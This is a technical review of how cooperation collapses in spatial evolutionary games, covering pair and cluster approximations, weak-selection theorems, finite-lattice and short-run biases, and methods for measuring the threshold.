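Tanh has the same sign as its argument, and here U_D − U_C = zρ(b − 1). Defectors therefore earn more at every density when b is above 1, and cooperators die out, while cooperators take over when b is below 1. The long-run density of cooperators jumps from one to zero at b = 1, and the noise K affects only the speed of the change. Hauert and Szabó describe the same jump in the cost scaling, at r = 0.

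Every lattice threshold is compared with a temptation of b = 1, because any cooperation that lasts above that value results from who meets whom. On the square lattice without self-interaction at K = 0.1, this effect raises the threshold to about b = 1.036.

The two scalings differ in how fast cooperators disappear. In the weak scaling, defectors gain only from exploiting cooperators, so their advantage shrinks as cooperators become rare, and the density of cooperators eventually falls as 2K/[z(b − 1)t]. With four partners, K = 0.1 and b = 1.05, this is 1/t, so about 1 per cent of players still cooperate after 100 steps and 0.1 per cent after 1,000. In the cost scaling, the defector's advantage is zr at any density, so cooperators decline exponentially.

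### Pair approximation

The next step up keeps track of neighbouring pairs. Hauert and Szabó set out the method for four neighbours:

1. The unknowns are the probabilities that two neighbouring sites hold CC, CD, DC or DD. They add up to 1, and CD and DC are equally likely, so two numbers describe the population.
2. Take a defector A next to a cooperator B. Each has three other neighbours, which gives 64 possible arrangements around the pair.
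3. Assign each arrangement a probability by assuming that a player's neighbours depend on that player and on nothing else. For three sites in a row, this means p(s, s′, s″) = p(s, s′) × p(s′, s″)/p(s′). This assumption is called the closure.
4. Work out both payoffs in each arrangement and the probability that A copies B. If A does so and n of its other neighbours cooperate, n + 1 new CC pairs appear.
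5. Do the same for B copying A, add everything up, and solve for the mixture that no longer changes.

For example, suppose that 20 per cent of players cooperate and that half of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators. The pair probabilities are then 0.1 for CC, 0.1 each for CD and DC, and 0.7 for DD. A defector's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. Under the closure, the probability that a defector beside a cooperator has no other cooperating neighbour is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. In a random mixture with the same density, it would be 0.51. The approximation therefore captures the clustering that lets cooperators survive.

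Pair approximation correctly predicts coexistence at temptations above 1, but it greatly overestimates the temptation at which cooperation ends. In the cost scaling at K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó obtained a threshold of r = 0.290, nearly 14 times the simulated 0.0211. In the weak scaling, Szabó and colleagues found that the predicted threshold rises to 2 as the noise goes to zero, while the simulated one falls to 1.

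The threshold of b = 2 follows from the closure. Under the closure, when cooperators are very rare, a defector beside a cooperator almost certainly has no other cooperating neighbour, so it earns b. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 2 and wins the contest as long as b is below 2. The equations at zero noise confirm that rare cooperators multiply for b up to exactly 2. In the cost scaling, the defector earns 1 + r and the cooperator earns 2 − 2r, which are equal at r = 1/3. The predicted threshold of 0.290 is a little lower because of the noise.

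On a real square lattice, a defector beside a colony often touches several of its members. One such defector, earning 2b from two cooperators, defeats a 2 × 2 block at zero noise. The closure leaves out this defector because it does not account for links between A's neighbours and B's neighbours. For the same reason, it gives identical results for a square lattice and a random network with four neighbours per player, although simulations on the two give different results.

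The closure is also inaccurate over long distances. It builds up the correlation between two distant sites link by link, so the correlation fades within a few sites. Near the threshold, however, the correlation length on the lattice grows without limit, and whole regions lose their last colony of cooperators. The pair equations give every neighbourhood the same average mixture of strategies, so they cannot represent a population in which only some regions have cooperators.

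### Larger clusters and the wrong kind of transition

The natural way to improve the approximation is to track larger groups of sites. The smallest loop on the square lattice has four sites, so a 2 × 2 block is the smallest group that can contain the problematic defector. When Szabó and colleagues used 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 blocks for the game without self-interaction, the predicted threshold peaked at intermediate noise and fell to 1 at both extremes, as in the simulations. The 3 × 3 blocks also matched the simulated values more closely.

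The block size needed for an accurate approximation depends on the lattice. On the Kagome lattice, a three-site block is enough to give the correct zero-noise threshold of 3/2. On the lattice of four-site cliques, a four-site block still overestimates the threshold, while an eight-site block (two linked cliques) closely matches the simulations for K below 0.3.

An approximation that fits most of the curve better can still get the end wrong. Szabó and Tőke compared simulations of the game with self-interaction at K = 0.1 to approximations based on groups of two, four, five and six sites, the largest of which has 20 unknown probabilities. The five-site approximation fitted best in the middle of the curve, but it was the only one of the three larger groups to predict a jump at the end.

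| Method (four neighbours, self-interaction, K = 0.1) | How the density reaches zero |
|---|---|
| Four-site approximation | in a straight line |
| Five-site approximation | in a jump |
| Six-site approximation | in a straight line |
| Simulation | as a power law with exponent 0.56 |

All three predictions are wrong, and using a larger cluster would only narrow the range of b in which the error is visible. Any such approximation is a finite set of smooth equations. Close to the point where rare cooperators can just multiply, these reduce to the growth and crowding terms of Villegas and Meloni's equation, dρ/dt = gρ − hρ². If h is positive, the density falls linearly. If h is negative, cooperators help one another more than they crowd one another, and the density jumps. The sign of h can change with the choice of cluster, as it apparently did between four, five and six sites. Except in special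 cases, these equations cannot give an exponent of 0.56 or 0.58, because they do not include random local extinctions.

A cluster approximation is therefore weak evidence about whether cooperation falls suddenly or smoothly. For the eight-neighbour game, Szabó and Tőke found that the approximation converged slowly as the clusters grew, which suggests that short-range correlations matter more there.

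### Random networks

On some networks the straight line is correct. Hauert and Szabó found a linear fall at K = 0.1 on random regular graphs, in which every player has the same number of neighbours. *Cooperation in noisy case* reports the same linear fall in the weak scaling, with simulations at K = 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2.

The explanation is that a large random graph puts far more players within reach than a square lattice does. On a square lattice, 40 sites are exactly ten steps from a given site. A large random graph has almost no short loops, so around any player it looks like a tree that branches three ways at every step. On an infinite tree of this kind, 78,732 players are exactly ten steps away. Colonies of cooperators that drift and split on such a network seldom meet related colonies, so each one faces roughly the average density of the whole population. The crowding term hρ² is therefore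 accurate even close to the threshold, and the exponent is 1.

Directed percolation has this exponent on trees and on lattices of four or more dimensions. Cooperation on random graphs is the same spreading process, and it falls linearly because local fluctuations average out there.

A few long links are enough to make the fall in cooperation linear. Hauert and Szabó found this after rewiring 3 per cent of the links of a square lattice while keeping four neighbours per player. At that rate, about one player in eight has a long link. Close to the threshold, strategies on a plain lattice are correlated over regions much larger than eight sites, so every such region would contain many links to distant parts of the population.

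Cooperation declines more gently near the threshold on a random graph than on the square lattice. When the distance to the threshold has shrunk to a tenth of its original value, 10 per cent of the original density of cooperators remains on the random graph, against 26 per cent on the square lattice. The final drop on the random graph is therefore smaller and looks less like a collapse.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that pair approximation is more reliable on graphs without loops. On random graphs it predicts the right kind of transition but misplaces the threshold, especially at low noise. A defector on a tree can touch only one member of a connected colony of cooperators, but it can sit between two colonies that were recently joined, and the approximation underestimates how often this happens.

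### Approximate master equations

Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, tracked more detail than pairs of neighbouring players. In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot, the pot is multiplied, and all group members share it equally. Each group in their model is a player and its neighbours on a random regular graph.

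The equations group players by strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate, which gives ten classes when each player has four neighbours. A player changes class when it or one of its neighbours switches strategy. The rates at which neighbours switch are averages over the whole population, so the method still ignores loops. Takiguchi and Nemoto compared the method with simulations of 100,000 players.

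At zero noise, the density of cooperators is constant over ranges of the multiplier and jumps between them. For groups of five, the jumps occur at 2.5 and 5 in both the equations and the simulations. The jumps have the same cause as the steps in Nowak and May's deterministic model. At a noise level of K = 1, cooperation instead changes gradually with the multiplier.

The two methods give different results at zero noise when the multiplier is above 5. Contributors then get back more than they put in, but isolated defectors still earn more than their neighbours and form small wandering gangs like those on the square lattice. On a finite graph, the gangs merge until only one is left, and the density of defectors falls as 1/t during this process. The equations describe an infinite tree, where some gangs never meet, so defectors persist at a fixed density.

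Takiguchi and Nemoto also gave the version for the prisoner's dilemma in the cost scaling, with cost c and benefit B. With four neighbours, jumps at zero noise can occur only where B/c equals 4/n, such as 4 or 2. Cooperators cannot survive at any noise unless B/c exceeds 2, because below that ratio even the best-placed cooperator beside a defector earns less than the worst-placed defector. The bound is valid but very loose on the square lattice, where the simulated threshold of r = 0.0211 corresponds to a B/c of about 48.

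When noise is very high, their equations predict that cooperators die out at every B/c, whereas the best-known exact rule in the field is more favorable to cooperation.

### Weak selection and the number of neighbours

In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak proposed that natural selection favours cooperation on a graph when B/c exceeds the number of neighbours. They derived the rule with a pair approximation and assumed weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly change a player's chance of reproducing. Mathematicians later proved versions of the rule.

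*Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) gives a proof for infinite lattices of three or more dimensions, a case that Cox, Durrett and Perkins had also covered. Each player has a fitness of 1 + w × payoff, where w is small. In death–birth updating, a random player dies and one of its neighbours takes the empty site, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. In birth–death updating, players reproduce at a rate equal to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour.

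The proof starts from the voter model, the case w = 0, in which payoffs do not matter and everyone copies random neighbours. Each player's strategy can be traced back through the players who passed it on, and this trail is a random walk. If two players' walks meet, both inherited their strategy from the same ancestor and must agree; otherwise, their strategies are independent draws from the starting mixture.

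Let a be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour defects, and let κ be the number of neighbours per player. Durrett shows that a player reached by a random two-step walk from the cooperator also defects with probability a, and one reached by a three-step walk defects with probability (1 + 1/κ)a. The extra 1/κ appears because a two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/κ.

The rule follows from comparing a cooperator with its rivals, counting payoffs per neighbour:

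- Under death–birth updating, rivals for an empty site are two steps apart. The cooperator always pays c, and its rival pays with probability 1 − a. The cooperator receives B with probability 1 − a, and its rival with probability 1 − (1 + 1/κ)a. The difference is a(B/κ − c), which is positive when B/c > κ.
- Under birth–death updating, rivals are direct neighbours. Both receive B with probability 1 − a, so the benefits cancel. The difference is −ac, and cooperators lose whatever the benefit.

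A cooperator's donations help it only if they reach players other than those it competes with. Noisy pairwise imitation, like birth–death updating, makes direct neighbours compete with each other. At high noise its copying probability is close to 1/2 − (P_x − P_y)/4K, so 1/K acts as the strength of selection and the result is the same as for birth–death updating. Cooperators therefore die out at any B/c in Takiguchi and Nemoto's equations. The coexistence that Hauert and Szabó found below r = 0.0211 at K = 0.1 is thus an effect of strong selection, and the rule B/c > κ does not apply to it. With four neighbours the rule would put the threshold at r = 1/3, about 16 times too high.

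### An exact cooperation curve

Durrett's theorems also determine the kind of transition. For small w, the density of cooperators over large distances follows a reaction–diffusion equation, which combines spreading in space with the local growth of a well-mixed population playing a slightly altered game. In the cost scaling with death–birth updating, cooperators take over when B/c is above κ and defectors take over when it is below, so the density jumps from one to zero as B/c falls past κ, with no range of coexistence.

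The weak scaling gives a different picture under the same updating. On a cubic lattice with six neighbours, Durrett's formulas and the simulated meeting probabilities the paper reports yield this curve:

| Temptation b | Share of cooperators as selection becomes very weak |
|---|---|
| below about 1.24 | 100% |
| 1.3 | 76% |
| 1.4 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 24% |
| 1.8 | 11% |
| 2.0 | about 4% |
| above about 2.1 | 0% |

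The density of cooperators here falls continuously and reaches zero linearly, at a temptation above 2, the usual limit for the prisoner's dilemma. Under birth–death updating, the same formulas give a switch from all cooperators to all defectors at exactly b = 1, as in a well-mixed population. Whether the transition is abrupt or gradual therefore depends on the payoffs and the update rule, even in a setting simple enough for proofs.

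The theorems leave two gaps that matter for the collapse seen in simulations. How small w must be depends on the payoffs, so for any fixed w the theorems do not determine the behaviour very close to the threshold. The method also fails in two dimensions, where two random walks always meet eventually, so the voter model has no lasting mixture of strategies for selection to act on. Durrett points out that the overall pattern nevertheless resembles Hauert's square-lattice simulations of death–birth updating with strong selection, including equilibrium densities that vary linearly with the payoffs where both strategies coexist.

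Other exact results cover finite populations, where one strategy eventually takes over by chance. Cooperation is "favoured" if cooperators are more likely to take over than they would be if payoffs had no effect, so a favoured strategy can still lose most of the time. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that weak selection never favours cooperation under birth–death updating, whatever the starting arrangement, and gives a formula for death–birth updating. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the conditions for favouring cooperation to networks whose links differ in strength, using an "effective degree" in place of the number of neighbours. It requires the total strength of links to be the same for every player. Neither result gives a long-run density of cooperators,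 so neither yields a cooperation curve.

*Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection* (Cox and Durrett, 2015) connects the finite and infinite cases for wrapped lattices of N sites in d dimensions. The infinite-lattice description holds if the selection strength w is much greater than N^(−2/d). When w is between that value and 1/N, the lattice behaves like a single well-mixed population playing the altered game, and when w is well below 1/N, selection has no effect. For a cubic lattice with 100 sites a side, the two boundaries are about 0.0001 and 0.000001.

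### Theorems at full selection strength

Few theorems cover games in which payoffs strongly influence copying. Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, studied death–birth updating in which a player copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff, with all payoffs positive. Because payoffs affect every copying event, the random-walk method does not work here, so they compared the game with simpler processes.

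One theorem guarantees that defectors take over the prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice with eight neighbours if T − S is more than 55 times R − P. For payoffs close to the weak scaling, where R − P is about 1, this requires a temptation above 55. The condition can hold at ordinary temptations only if mutual cooperation is barely better than mutual defection. The theorem therefore proves that cooperation collapses at some temptation but does not help locate the threshold.

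More can be proved on a line where each player has two neighbours, because the boundary between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors moves one site at a time, and its average direction of movement follows from the payoffs of a few players. Under death–birth updating, if R = 1 and S and P are only just above zero, cooperators are guaranteed to take over for any T up to about 3.24. Under noisy pairwise imitation, cooperators on a line die out at every b above 1, because each cooperator at a boundary earns less than the defector beside it. Death–birth updating ignores the boundary player's own payoff, and a cooperator at the boundary has a fellow cooperator earning 2 on its other side.

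Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, studied players who revise one at a time and always copy their best-earning neighbour, a rule similar to unconditional imitation. They proved that a population on a line freezes into a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors when 2R > T + P, which in the weak scaling means b < 2. It freezes because pairs of defectors between longer blocks of cooperators are stable. Each defector in a pair has a cooperating neighbour who earns 1 and a defecting neighbour who earns b, so it keeps defecting. The cooperator next to the pair has a defecting neighbour who earns b and a cooperating neighbour who earns 2, so it keeps cooperating when b < 2.

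Foxall and Lanchier expect defectors to win on the line when b is above 2, by the symmetry of their argument, but they could not prove it. The length of a block is hard to control because a single switch can join two neighbouring blocks, so the length can jump by any amount.

Their theorems do not cover the prisoner's dilemma in two or more dimensions. The proof that cooperation survives in those dimensions requires a cooperator surrounded by cooperators to earn more than any defector can. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector surrounded by cooperators earns more than that cooperator, so a block of cooperators is safe only if no such defector appears beside it.

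## Small lattices and short runs

The threshold b_c refers to a very large lattice. On a finite lattice of N sites, noisy imitation always ends in a uniform state, because N − 1 copying events in a row are enough to replace every cooperator with a defector. The smallest probability q, over all mixed patterns, of reaching a uniform state within N revisions is extremely small but not zero. The chance that the lattice is still mixed after nN revisions is at most (1 − q)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

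De Oliveira and Dickman point out in *How to simulate the quasi-stationary state* that anyone who simulates the "stationary" properties of a model with an absorbing state is studying its quasi-stationary state, the long-lived mixture before extinction. Let P(t) be the probability that a run is still mixed at time t, and p_n(t) the probability that it is mixed and contains n cooperators. Both shrink as t grows, but the ratio p_n(t)/P(t) settles at a fixed value for each n. The average density of cooperators in the surviving runs then stays constant while the number of surviving runs keeps falling.

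The chance of extinction per step is also constant in this state, so lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, as de Oliveira and Dickman confirmed for the contact process in *Quasi-stationary simulation*. Even if the mean lifetime is ten times the length of a run, about one run in ten ends early in extinction. A flat density does not show that extinction is near. *Unusual properties of contact processes on percolated graphs* (2024) describes a contact process on a line that persists "until suddenly and without warning it dies".

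If players only imitate their neighbours, no lattice can eliminate the all-defector absorbing state. Clusters of cooperators postpone extinction for a time that depends on the temptation and the size of the lattice. Current work sometimes overlooks this. For example, *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) concludes from simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice that spatial structure eliminates the absorbing state.

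### How long the mixture lasts

Below the threshold, the mean lifetime grows exponentially with the number of sites. Huang, Chen and Lin (2022) explain this kind of growth in *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* by dividing the lattice into patches about one correlation length wide. Each patch loses a strategy more or less independently, so the whole lattice loses it only if all the patches lose it at about the same time. If each patch has an even chance of losing it in a given period, ten patches all lose it together about once in 1,000 periods, and a hundred patches about once in 10^30.

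At the threshold, the correlation length is longer than the side of any lattice, so the whole lattice acts as one patch and the lifetime grows only as a power of the side L. For directed percolation in two dimensions, the exponent is 1.295/0.733, or about 1.77.

Above the threshold, cooperators decline everywhere at some rate γ. On a lattice of N sites, the last one disappears when N × exp(−γt) is about 1, which happens after a time of about ln(N)/γ. A lattice with a hundred times as many sites keeps its cooperators only about 4.6/γ longer.

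| Temptation | Lifetime grows as | Change when the side grows from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below b_c | exp(constant × L²) | the exponent becomes 100 times as large |
| At b_c | L^1.77 | 58 times as long |
| Above b_c | ln L | 1.5 times as long |

*The Contact Process on Random Graphs and Galton-Watson Trees* (2018) recounts proofs of the exponential and logarithmic cases for the contact process on a line. For directed percolation in general, Janssen, Lübeck and Stenull (2007) note in *Finite-size scaling of directed percolation in the steady state* that the lifetime grows exponentially with the system's volume when activity can last.

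Huang and colleagues studied rock-paper-scissors, not the prisoner's dilemma. In their game, a winner gains g and a loser loses 1. They averaged the extinction time over 10,000 runs for each setting. In a well-mixed population, the extinction time grew exponentially with population size when g was above 1, linearly when g was 1, and logarithmically when g was below 1. On a two-dimensional grid, it grew exponentially at every g they tried, including 0.

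This last result does not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and can recover when it becomes rare. Cooperators above b_c have no strategy to beat, and they die out on a grid in a time that grows logarithmically with its size. In a well-mixed population, their extinction time never grows exponentially with population size. *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* (2009) gives the mean time to a uniform state, starting from equal numbers, as ln 2 × N for small populations and proportional to ln N for large ones. In small populations, chance outweighs payoffs, so cooperators sometimes take over.

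The way a mixture's lifetime grows with lattice size can also show whether cooperators and defectors would coexist for long on a large lattice. *Intransitivity and coexistence in four species cyclic games* (2012) measures the time by which half of all runs have lost a species. This time grows exponentially with system size below a critical value of a model parameter, and logarithmically above it. The same measurement can be made for cooperators and defectors on a few small lattices, where extinction is quick enough to observe.

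### How far the threshold blurs

According to Janssen and colleagues, a finite lattice rounds off and shifts a continuous transition when its side L is not much larger than the correlation length. The correlation length is proportional to |b − b_c|^−0.733, so it exceeds L in a range of temptations around b_c whose width is proportional to L^(−1/0.733), or L^−1.36. At the threshold, the density in surviving runs is proportional to L^(−0.583/0.733), or L^−0.80.

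| Side L | Blurred range of b | Share of the range from b = 1 to 1.0356 | Lifetime at b_c (steps) | Density in surviving runs at b_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.017 | 47% | 200 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 5% | 3,400 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 2% | 12,000 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.00008 | 0.2% | 200,000 | 0.4% |

These figures use 1 for the unknown constant in each power law, so only the comparison between rows is reliable. At noise K = 0.1 without self-interaction, cooperators survive over a range of b above 1. If the constant for the blurred range were 5, a lattice of side 100 would blur about a quarter of that survival range.

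The lattice size needed also depends on the version of the game. In the cost scaling at K = 0.1, cooperators die out at r = 0.0211, and by the same estimate a lattice of side 20 blurs 80 per cent of the range. With self-interaction at K = 1, coexistence covers a range of 0.32 in b, and a lattice of side 20 blurs only 5 per cent of it.

The estimate also raises a doubt about one measurement of the density exponent. Santos and colleagues' plot for K = 1 without self-interaction extends to within a few ten-thousandths of the threshold, where the correlation length is probably larger than their lattices.

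### Collapse that comes too early

On a lattice of fixed size, the lifetime of cooperation shrinks rapidly as b approaches b_c from below. Once it is shorter than the run, most runs end with all defectors, so the apparent threshold is roughly the temptation at which the lifetime equals the length of the run. On a small lattice, longer runs therefore push the apparent threshold further below b_c.

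Cooperators can also die out by chance early in a run. A random start scatters them, and most disappear before the rest have formed clusters. Hauert and Szabó warn that in a finite system the share of cooperators should not fall too low before the system reaches the stationary state.

A public goods game shows how a small lattice can mislead. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, let cooperators pay to punish defectors and let defectors pay to punish cooperators. On a lattice of side 800, punishing and non-punishing cooperators both almost vanished at first, and the punishing ones survived only in a small cluster inside a region of non-punishing defectors. That cluster then grew until it filled the lattice after 6,000 steps. On a much smaller lattice, defectors would probably have won, and most repeat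 runs would have given the same wrong result.

Averaging over runs can hide early extinctions. Suppose cooperators have died out in 60 of 100 runs and make up 10 per cent of players in the other 40. The average is 4 per cent, which matches none of the runs. If extinct runs count as zero, the average equals the density in surviving runs multiplied by the share of runs that survive. The average therefore falls as runs get longer, and near the threshold the plotted slope mostly reflects how many runs survived. The tiny densities in the 2026 census of surviving clusters are averages of this kind. Runs that end with all cooperators distort the average upward because they count as a density of 1.

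Averaging only over surviving runs removes this problem but creates others. Above the threshold, each surviving run has at least one cooperator, so the average never reaches zero. *Quasi-stationary analysis of the contact process on annealed scale-free networks* (2011) describes this remnant as a few active sites, with a density that shrinks as 1/N. At the threshold the remnant is much larger, as the last column of the table above shows. A curve that stops at 2.6 per cent can look like a small jump, which probably contributed to the apparent jumps that Santos and colleagues saw at high noise. At K = 10 without self-interaction, the blurring estimated above covers about a fifth of the coexistence range for side 200.

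The surviving runs also become too few to average reliably. De Oliveira and Dickman explain that one has to average over a middle period, after the starting pattern has lost its influence and before the average fluctuates wildly. This period is long well below b_c, but above b_c cooperation dies out in nearly all runs before the period begins.

### Cooperation that is still dying

Short runs cause the opposite error. At b_c, the density of cooperators falls as t^−0.451. Starting from equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and again taking the constant as 1, about 2 per cent of players still cooperate after 1,000 steps and 0.8 per cent after 10,000. Slightly above b_c, the density falls almost identically until the relaxation time has passed.

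The relaxation time grows as |b − b_c|^−1.295 as the temptation b approaches the threshold b_c, so a run of t steps is too short to distinguish b from b_c when they differ by less than about t^−0.77.

| Run length (steps) | Range of b that the run cannot resolve |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 0.00014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |

The 2025 simulations of social welfare ran for 50 generations. By this estimate, runs that short blur the collapse point by more than the width of the range of temptations above 1 at which cooperators survive without self-interaction at K = 0.1.

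A small lattice and a short run bias the estimated threshold in opposite directions, so the errors can partly cancel. Two studies that use small lattices and short runs may therefore agree on a threshold by coincidence.

More noise also requires longer runs. At K = 1, Santos and colleagues followed the decay of the density for about 10,000 steps. At K = 10 and K = 100, they needed about ten times as many steps and used 400 runs instead of 200 to reduce the fluctuations.

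If players differ permanently, even very long runs may be too short, because the density of cooperators can decay slowly over a range of temptations. *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) reports such a decay for temptations between 1.4 and 1.51, on lattices of side 1,800 where some players have more influence than others.

### The game as a Markov chain

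For very small lattices, it is possible to calculate the lifetime directly. Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, treat the game as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one and some states have no exit. Their players use noisy pairwise imitation, and all of them revise in every round. The calculation has four steps:

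1. Each complete pattern of cooperators and defectors is one state, so N sites have 2^N states.
2. A matrix M lists the probability of going from each state to each other state in one round.
3. Deleting the rows and columns for all-cooperate and all-defect leaves a smaller matrix M*, which describes movement among mixed patterns only.
4. The mean time to a uniform state, starting from a randomly chosen pattern, is the sum of all entries of (I − M*)⁻¹ divided by 2^N, where I is the identity matrix.

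This time is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the spectral radius of M*, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. After enough rounds, the probability that the population is still mixed is multiplied by ρ each round. If ρ is 0.999, one in a thousand surviving runs ends each round, and the mean lifetime is 1,000 rounds. If ρ is 0.999999, it is a million rounds. *Theoretical analysis of a Stochastic Approximation approach for computing Quasi-Stationary distributions* (2014) uses the same formula for Markov chains in general.

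Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on the snowdrift game, with lattices of 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 sites. The average time over 1,000 simulated runs was close to 1/(1 − ρ). The matrix becomes too large to use the formula on much larger lattices, since a 4 × 4 lattice has 65,536 states and a 6 × 6 lattice has about 69 billion.

They simulated only the prisoner's dilemma. In their payoffs, mutual cooperation earns c and exploiting a cooperator earns 1, so b = 1/c and the noise becomes 0.1/c in the units used here. The threshold of about 1.036 corresponds to c of about 0.966, so coexistence at temptations above 1 is limited to the top few per cent of their range for c, which runs from 0 to 1. On square lattices, they found that the time taken to reach a uniform state changes sharply with c, and they expect a phase transition in this time on an infinite network.

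They also object that many studies, including Szabó and Tőke's, treat a quasi-stationary density as the true long-run outcome. This is strictly speaking correct, but it barely affects measurements on large lattices. As the lattice grows, the quasi-stationary density approaches the density of an infinite lattice, where coexistence does last. The objection matters on small lattices and close to the threshold.

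To measure the density of the temporary mixture, Cheng and colleagues modified the game so that neither strategy can die out. When the population reaches all-cooperate or all-defect, it immediately returns to its previous pattern. For a snowdrift game on 36 sites, the modified game quickly settled at the density that the original game held for a long time before one strategy died out.

De Oliveira and Dickman compared this method with the exact quasi-stationary distribution for a contact process in which every site is a neighbour of every other. Well inside the active range, the two agreed. Near the threshold and beyond it, where the method would be most useful, it gave far too much weight to states with almost no active sites. This happens because the method returns the process to its previous pattern, which is only one step from extinction, so the process lingers there.

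They proposed a better rule, in which the program keeps a list of 1,000 to 10,000 patterns from earlier in the same run and occasionally replaces one of them with the current pattern. When the process is about to go extinct, the program resets it to a random pattern from the list. At the threshold of the contact process, the rule matched the precision of averaging over surviving runs in about a tenth of the computing time. It uses nothing specific to the contact process, so it should also work for a lattice game with noisy imitation.

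### Mutation as a remedy

Another way to avoid accidental extinction is to let players occasionally change strategy at random. Shen, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, using the optional public goods game, where players can cooperate, defect or stay out as "loners" for a small fixed payoff. In earlier simulations of 2,000 × 2,000 sites without mutation, only loners survived when the multiplier r was below 2, all three strategies coexisted between 2 and 4.6005, and loners died out above 4.6005.

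Shen and colleagues used a lattice of 200 × 200 sites. Without mutation, it gave the wrong result near both boundaries, since defectors died out at r = 2.02 and loners sometimes died out at r = 4.6. When each revising player switched at random with probability one in a million, the small lattice reproduced both thresholds. The team averaged the last 5,000 of each run's 100,000 steps over 100 runs.

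The range of mutation rates that worked was wider on the larger lattice:

| Lattice | Rates that work at r = 2.02 | Rates that work at r = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 200 × 200 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |

If the rate of random switches is too low, a lost strategy does not return soon enough, and if it is too high, the switches change the game itself. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues report that a rate of one in a million is enough on a 50 × 50 lattice at r = 4.6, which is not perfectly consistent with the table because this rate lies below the range given there.

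Their simulations without mutation also show that similar results across lattice sizes don't guarantee that the lattices are large enough. At r = 2.02, the results hardly changed between side lengths of 50 and 800 but differed from the result at 2,000. At r = 4.6, the result at side length 800 was close to the reference.

Mutation does not always reproduce the reference results. In a variant of the game with eight strategies, a mutation rate of one in a million on a 200 × 200 lattice gave different results, and no intermediate rate reproduced the reference results on a 50 × 50 lattice.

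Shen and colleagues expect the method to apply broadly, whatever the details of the game, but they did not test it on the two-strategy prisoner's dilemma. At low noise it would probably fail there. In the optional game, a lost strategy that returns at r = 2.02 or 4.6 can spread again, but in the prisoner's dilemma a single new cooperator among defectors earns nothing, while each of its neighbours earns b. At K = 0.1 and b = 1.03, the chance that the cooperator passes on its strategy before switching back is only about one in 30,000. A 200 × 200 lattice with a mutation rate of one in a million produces about 4,000 new cooperators in 100,000 steps, so probably none of them would be imitated. At K = 0.4 and b = 1.05 the chance is about one in 15, so mutation could restart cooperation.

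Mutation also has a drawback in every game, because it leaves no absorbing state and so the density never reaches zero. We can estimate the size of the effect by ignoring space and chance and adding a small constant supply m of new cooperators to Villegas and Meloni's equation. At the threshold, where the growth rate of rare cooperators is zero, the density settles where hρ² = m, which gives ρ = √(m/h). With h = 1, the density at the threshold is 0.1 per cent if m is one in a million and 1 per cent if m is one in ten thousand.

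The sharp end of the curve therefore becomes a rounded tail. This hardly matters when plotting the whole curve, but it spoils measurements of the density exponent, which rely on the smallest densities. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that mutation may obscure exact transitions. Physicists deliberately use a similar method. Janssen and colleagues simulated directed percolation with a weak constant source of activity, which keeps a finite system from dying out. De Oliveira and Dickman note that repeating such simulations with weaker and weaker sources can recover the critical behaviour.

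### Measuring a threshold

A reliable measurement near the threshold under noisy imitation needs several lattice sizes and run lengths that grow with them:

1. Use at least three sides, each about twice the one before, and lengthen the runs in proportion to L^1.77. Each lattice then gets the same amount of time relative to its lifetime at the threshold.
2. Check that the density has settled by starting some runs with mostly cooperators and others with equal numbers. Under noisy imitation, a difference means that the runs are too short or that an early accident has eliminated one strategy.
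3. Report the share of runs that survive, together with the average density in those runs. Either number alone can mislead.
4. For each side, find the temptation at which half the runs die within the chosen time, and extrapolate to an infinite lattice by plotting these values against L^−1.36.
5. Plot density × L^0.80 against (b − b_c) × L^1.36. If the transition belongs to the directed percolation class and b_c is right, the points from all sizes fall on one curve.

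The extrapolation in step 4 also gives the constant missing from the estimates above. Suppose cooperation dies out in half the runs at b = 1.0300 on a lattice of side 100 and at b = 1.0334 on a lattice of side 200. The difference of 0.0034 implies a constant of about 3, which puts the threshold for an infinite lattice at about 1.0356.

The size of the fluctuations gives an independent check. De Oliveira and Dickman use the ratio ⟨ρ²⟩/⟨ρ⟩², the average of the squared density divided by the square of the average density. It equals 1 if the density never varies and 1.25 if the lattice spends half its time at a density of 0.1 and half at 0.3. Curves of this ratio for different lattice sizes cross near the threshold, so one can locate it without assuming a value for the density exponent. Janssen and colleagues found that a similar ratio has a characteristic value at the transition for the directed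 percolation class.

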